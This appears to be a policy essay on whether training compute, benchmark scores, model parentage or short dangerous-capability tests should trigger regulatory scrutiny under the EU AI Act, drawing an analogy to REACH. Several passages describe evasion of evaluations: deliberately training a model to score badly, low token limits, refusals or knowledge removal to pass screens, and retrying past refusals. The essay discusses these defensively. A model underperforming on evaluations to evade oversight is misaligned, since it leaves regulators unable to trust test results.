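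None of the four models led the field. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had an ECI of 154 a month before Kimi K2.5 came out, and GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The four show that low-compute training can match the leading models of several months earlier, but that may not be enough for designation under the AI Act. Epoch AI has no compute estimates for some stronger open-weight models of 2026, such as Kimi K2.6, so the table can't show how many of those are also below the threshold.

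Better training methods explain part of the pattern. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, gives a median factor of about 10, but its individual results range from 2 to 400 and it calls its method quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety institute MIRI, estimates a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

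These differences matter for a fixed threshold. If an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, developers could reach it with 10^25 in about two years at the slowest of these headline rates, 3 times a year, or in seven months at 60 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023 to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones, so small developers may gain less than these rates suggest.

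Extra computation at the time of use also improves performance. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and it usually does better with more steps. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further to reason this way. By Epoch AI's estimates, that added about 6% to the training computation and 7 points to the ECI score. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that heavy use of such methods could let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise take 10^26. This figure is illustrative, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, notes that many of the techniques plateau, after which more computation doesn't help.

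A developer can also use distillation, which means training a small model on a stronger model's answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that the small model gains some of the stronger model's ability without the computation that produced it. DeepSeek made distilled models from R1 using Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, but Epoch AI gives no ECI for them, so the table can't show how much of R1's ability they gained.

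There is even less evidence on specialised data. The ECI covers coding, maths, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing, so it provides little information about a model trained on DNA or protein sequences. Testing such models directly is expensive, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

Even the computation figure can be uncertain. In November 2026 the American company Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for initial training. Reflection then ran reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, on 10,500 chips for four weeks. If each chip averaged 270 trillion operations a second, well within its rated speed, the total including initial training would pass 10^25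 FLOP. Whether Beam is above the threshold therefore depends on the chips' average speed and how much of their work counts as training.

### General scores as a warning sign

General benchmarks take the least extra work to check, because most developers already run them. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren designed a screen based on such benchmarks for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Under this screen, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, needs no further testing. The rest take harder science and maths tests, and only those that pass go on to coding tasks. As a guide, a benchmark shouldn't cost more than $1,000 to run or take one skilled person more than three days.

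A trial with four benchmarks and 33 models combined the scores into one number and used GPT-4o's result, 0.99, as an example cut-off. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83 and Llama 3.1-405B scored 0.52. The screen would therefore have flagged DeepSeek-V3, which is below the EU's compute threshold, and cleared Llama 3.1-405B, which used nearly four times the threshold amount. This ranks the two models' general ability more accurately than compute does.

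The same trial seriously underrated DeepSeek-R1, which came third from bottom because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. It scored 50% on MMLU-Pro, so the screen would have cleared it at the first step, although Epoch AI rates it well above V3. Hobbhahn and colleagues flagged the failure and described the trial as a proof of concept. They want regulators to prescribe the test settings and be able to repeat the tests, because a developer could produce the same result on purpose by setting a low token limit.

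They also consider a developer that trains its model to score badly. Customers would see the poor scores, which would hurt a company that sells its model on quality. A company that planned to use the model only internally would have much less reason to avoid this.

An index like the ECI is harder to distort with one bad run, because it uses a model's best score on each benchmark under any settings, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). Across 53 models, the ECI correlated at 0.93 with ratings based on users' preferences. Its scores for individual models are less precise. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.5 runs from 145 to 155, so it would be unclear whether to flag the model under a cut-off of 150.

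The harder problem is inferring danger from general ability. The ECI also predicts some narrower skills, such as forecasting (with a correlation of 0.86 in *ForecastBench-Sim*, 2026), but forecasting is harmless. For hacking, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites evidence that success in simulated attacks rises steadily with general capability. The same paper describes models' help with biological weapons as uneven and dependent on the stage of the work.

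*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared models' general test scores with their errors on questions about laboratory protocols. Models with higher general scores made fewer errors, but those scores included some biology tests, which makes the link look closer than it is. Reasoning models often did better on the protocol questions than ordinary models with similar general scores. A trigger based on general scores would therefore tend to underrate reasoning models, the group for which low training computation is already most misleading.

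### Parentage and training data

Regulators could use a model's distillation history as a signal, similar to read-across in chemistry. If a model was distilled from one that failed a dangerous-capability test, a regulator could presume that the new model needs the same test. The developer already knows which model it distilled from, so the check takes almost no effort.

The presumption is strongest when a developer fine-tunes another model by adjusting its existing parameters. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and there is no obvious reason why most of the parent's knowledge would disappear. With distillation, the new model may learn only the skills its training examples covered. No study appears to report how often a dangerous skill passes from one model to another, so the accuracy of this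 signal is unknown.

A developer could hide the parent model or buy its outputs through another company. An honest developer might not know a model's full ancestry either, because the web now contains a lot of AI-written text. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises a harder case, in which a regulated model produces a new architecture that its developer uses to train another model below the threshold. If descent covers ideas as well as parameters and outputs, almost every new model will soon have a regulated ancestor.

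Meta used a looser comparison for its Code World Model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that the model did no better on chemical and biological tests than similar open models such as gpt-oss-120b. This is a reasonable argument that releasing the model adds little risk, but only if those older models are safe.

Training on hazardous data works more like a structural alert, a chemical feature such as an aromatic amine group that suggests a molecule may damage DNA. A model trained on virology protocols may have learned something dangerous. But ordinary biology papers contain much of the same material, so the signal would flag many harmless models. Clearing a model because it wasn't trained on hazardous data is also risky, since a user can later fine-tune it on that data or give it a search tool. A developer could also evade the check by adding the data afterward.

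This signal has no published accuracy figure either. The closest evidence comes from experiments in removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model. The experiments lower the model's scores on tests of that knowledge, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that lower scores don't prove the capability has gone.

### Short tests of dangerous skills

Developers already use short tests to decide which models need longer ones. One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), starts with public biology and hacking benchmarks, then moves to in-depth evaluations. The assessment gave the framework only 10% for defining its thresholds in numbers. Without a fixed cut-off, the company can decide what counts as a warning after seeing the results.

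The best-known short test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). The questions deliberately cover knowledge related to truly dangerous facts, not the facts themselves. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that WMDP scores rise closely with general capability and computation, so the test adds less information to a general benchmark than its subject suggests.

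A high score on a knowledge test doesn't show that a model can do anything dangerous. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that the model scored 84% on the biology questions and 66% on the chemistry ones. It also knew more about cybersecurity than its predecessor but did no better on practical hacking challenges. If one model scored 60% on the chemistry questions and another scored 80%, the scores could help a regulator decide which to examine first, but they couldn't establish whether either model would help somebody make a weapon.

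Practical tasks are more informative. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), allows a direct comparison of short and long tests. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and also put them in a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Match on the short tasks | Match on the long attack |
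|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The short tasks ranked the two models in the same order as the long attack but made both look stronger than they were in that attack. This error is acceptable in a screen because a false alarm leads only to another test. Two models are far too few to estimate how often the short tasks would miss a dangerous one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) separately judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, though well behind the strongest closed US models.

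AISI's costs suggest that a regulator may not need to screen models for hacking ability before evaluating them fully. One attempt at the long attack cost about $85 with the Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so ten attempts with any of them would cost less than $1,000. Most of the expense is in building the network and employing people who can interpret the results, and a government would pay most of that only once.

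Biology has no equivalent, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that no single biological test can serve as a trigger. The nearest candidate is an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do a task with a model's help. Only Anthropic runs these trials with experts, and outsiders can't replicate them. Models already do so well on written questions that a written screen would flag most recent ones and give a regulator little help in choosing among them. One model answered 43.8% of laboratory troubleshooting questions correctly, against 22.1% for experts, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cautions that written tests may not predict success in the laboratory. The effect of models on the whole process of making a weapon is low and uncertain.

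A developer could also easily game a short test by teaching the model to refuse the questions or by removing the specific knowledge they cover. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the task a few times. Detecting removed knowledge is harder and would require private questions or trying to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning.

### Where the chemical analogy breaks down

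REACH and the AI Act both set a convenient numerical threshold, with an exception for a substance or AI model that falls below it but is still potent. Under both laws, the company holds much of the evidence.

Tonnage is a proxy for exposure, so the REACH triggers add information about hazard, which tonnage doesn't measure. Computation is a proxy for capability, which is closer to hazard, so a capability trigger for AI corrects an error in the proxy. Unlike the amount of solvent in a tonne, the capability that a given amount of computation produces changes over time, and the error grows as training becomes more efficient. Training with 10^25 FLOP now produces a far more capable model than it did in 2023.

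Unlike a molecule, whose properties stay the same, a model can also gain abilities after evaluation if somebody fine-tunes it, connects it to tools or lets it run for longer. An evaluation result therefore applies only to the version tested, under the stated conditions, and a regulator would have to decide which changes require a new test.

Unlike a chemical, an AI model can perform worse when it is tested, either because of its developer's choices or, as with DeepSeek-R1, because of a badly chosen setting. In toxicology, a negative result from a sound study is good evidence of safety for the effect tested. A negative result for AI is weaker evidence, because the examiner may have failed to bring out an ability that a more determined user would find. Positive results are more comparable between the two fields, since a model that breaks into a simulated network has demonstrated that ability.

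Chemists also have standard tests to confirm many of the hazards they screen for. If a substance has a structural alert for mutations, for example, the company can order an Ames test. AI developers have no standard follow-up test for a model that does well on virology questions.

### What should trigger scrutiny

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best first filter, to be followed by closer scrutiny. Its great advantage is that it can be estimated before there is a model to test. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that, as long as developers improved models mainly by making them bigger, regulators could track the chips and energy that large training runs need and roughly predict the resulting gains.

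The best reply is that if a compute threshold decides which models are tested, models below it, such as DeepSeek-R1, are never tested. Defenders of the threshold can adjust it. Ord suggests a second threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from extra computation during use. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes converting unusually heavy computation during use into an equivalent amount of training computation.

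However, lower thresholds catch more models. Epoch AI has counted 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP and warns that regulators will have to cope with large numbers of models or raise their thresholds over time. *The Closing Window* argues that thresholds should fall as training becomes more efficient. Both concerns are valid, but no single threshold can address them together. A compute threshold works better when it is set low and triggers cheap tests than when it triggers heavy duties.

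*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) supports capability triggers that combine general scores with tests for specific harms, because a model that trails the leaders in general ability can still be dangerous in one field. To save money, the paper would reserve costly tests for models that pass a general capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk fields. The second condition is important because a general threshold alone would exclude models that are weaker overall but dangerous in one field.

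Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that triggers based on dangerous properties reward developers for not investigating them. This objection is strong against rules that let developers choose whether to test, but much weaker against a rule that requires the same tests of everyone above a low threshold. They also point out that danger may emerge during training, when it is hardest to measure, and that a test at release does not address this.

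Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers, for example those that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This would cover a company's security and internal use of AI as well as its models, and a spending threshold would need fewer updates than a technical one. But like a tonnage threshold, it would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan could answer that new dangers will probably appear first at the largest companies. AISI found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading models in hacking, which gives a regulator some warning. That warning is useful only if somebody has the power to examine the smaller company's model.

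Others worry mainly about small and open developers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that a high compute threshold exempts small companies automatically, and any trigger below it removes some of that protection. Vanschoren warns that overly broad classification could burden smaller organisations disproportionately. According to AISI, open-weight models also benefit users, who can run them privately and cheaply, adapt them, and study them for safety research.

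These are good reasons to keep the first duty small, but not to exempt open-weight models from testing. Running a few prescribed benchmarks costs a few thousand dollars under the limits Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest, which is little compared with the cost of training a model at 10^24 FLOP. Open-weight models have to be tested before release because developers can't recall them once people have downloaded them.
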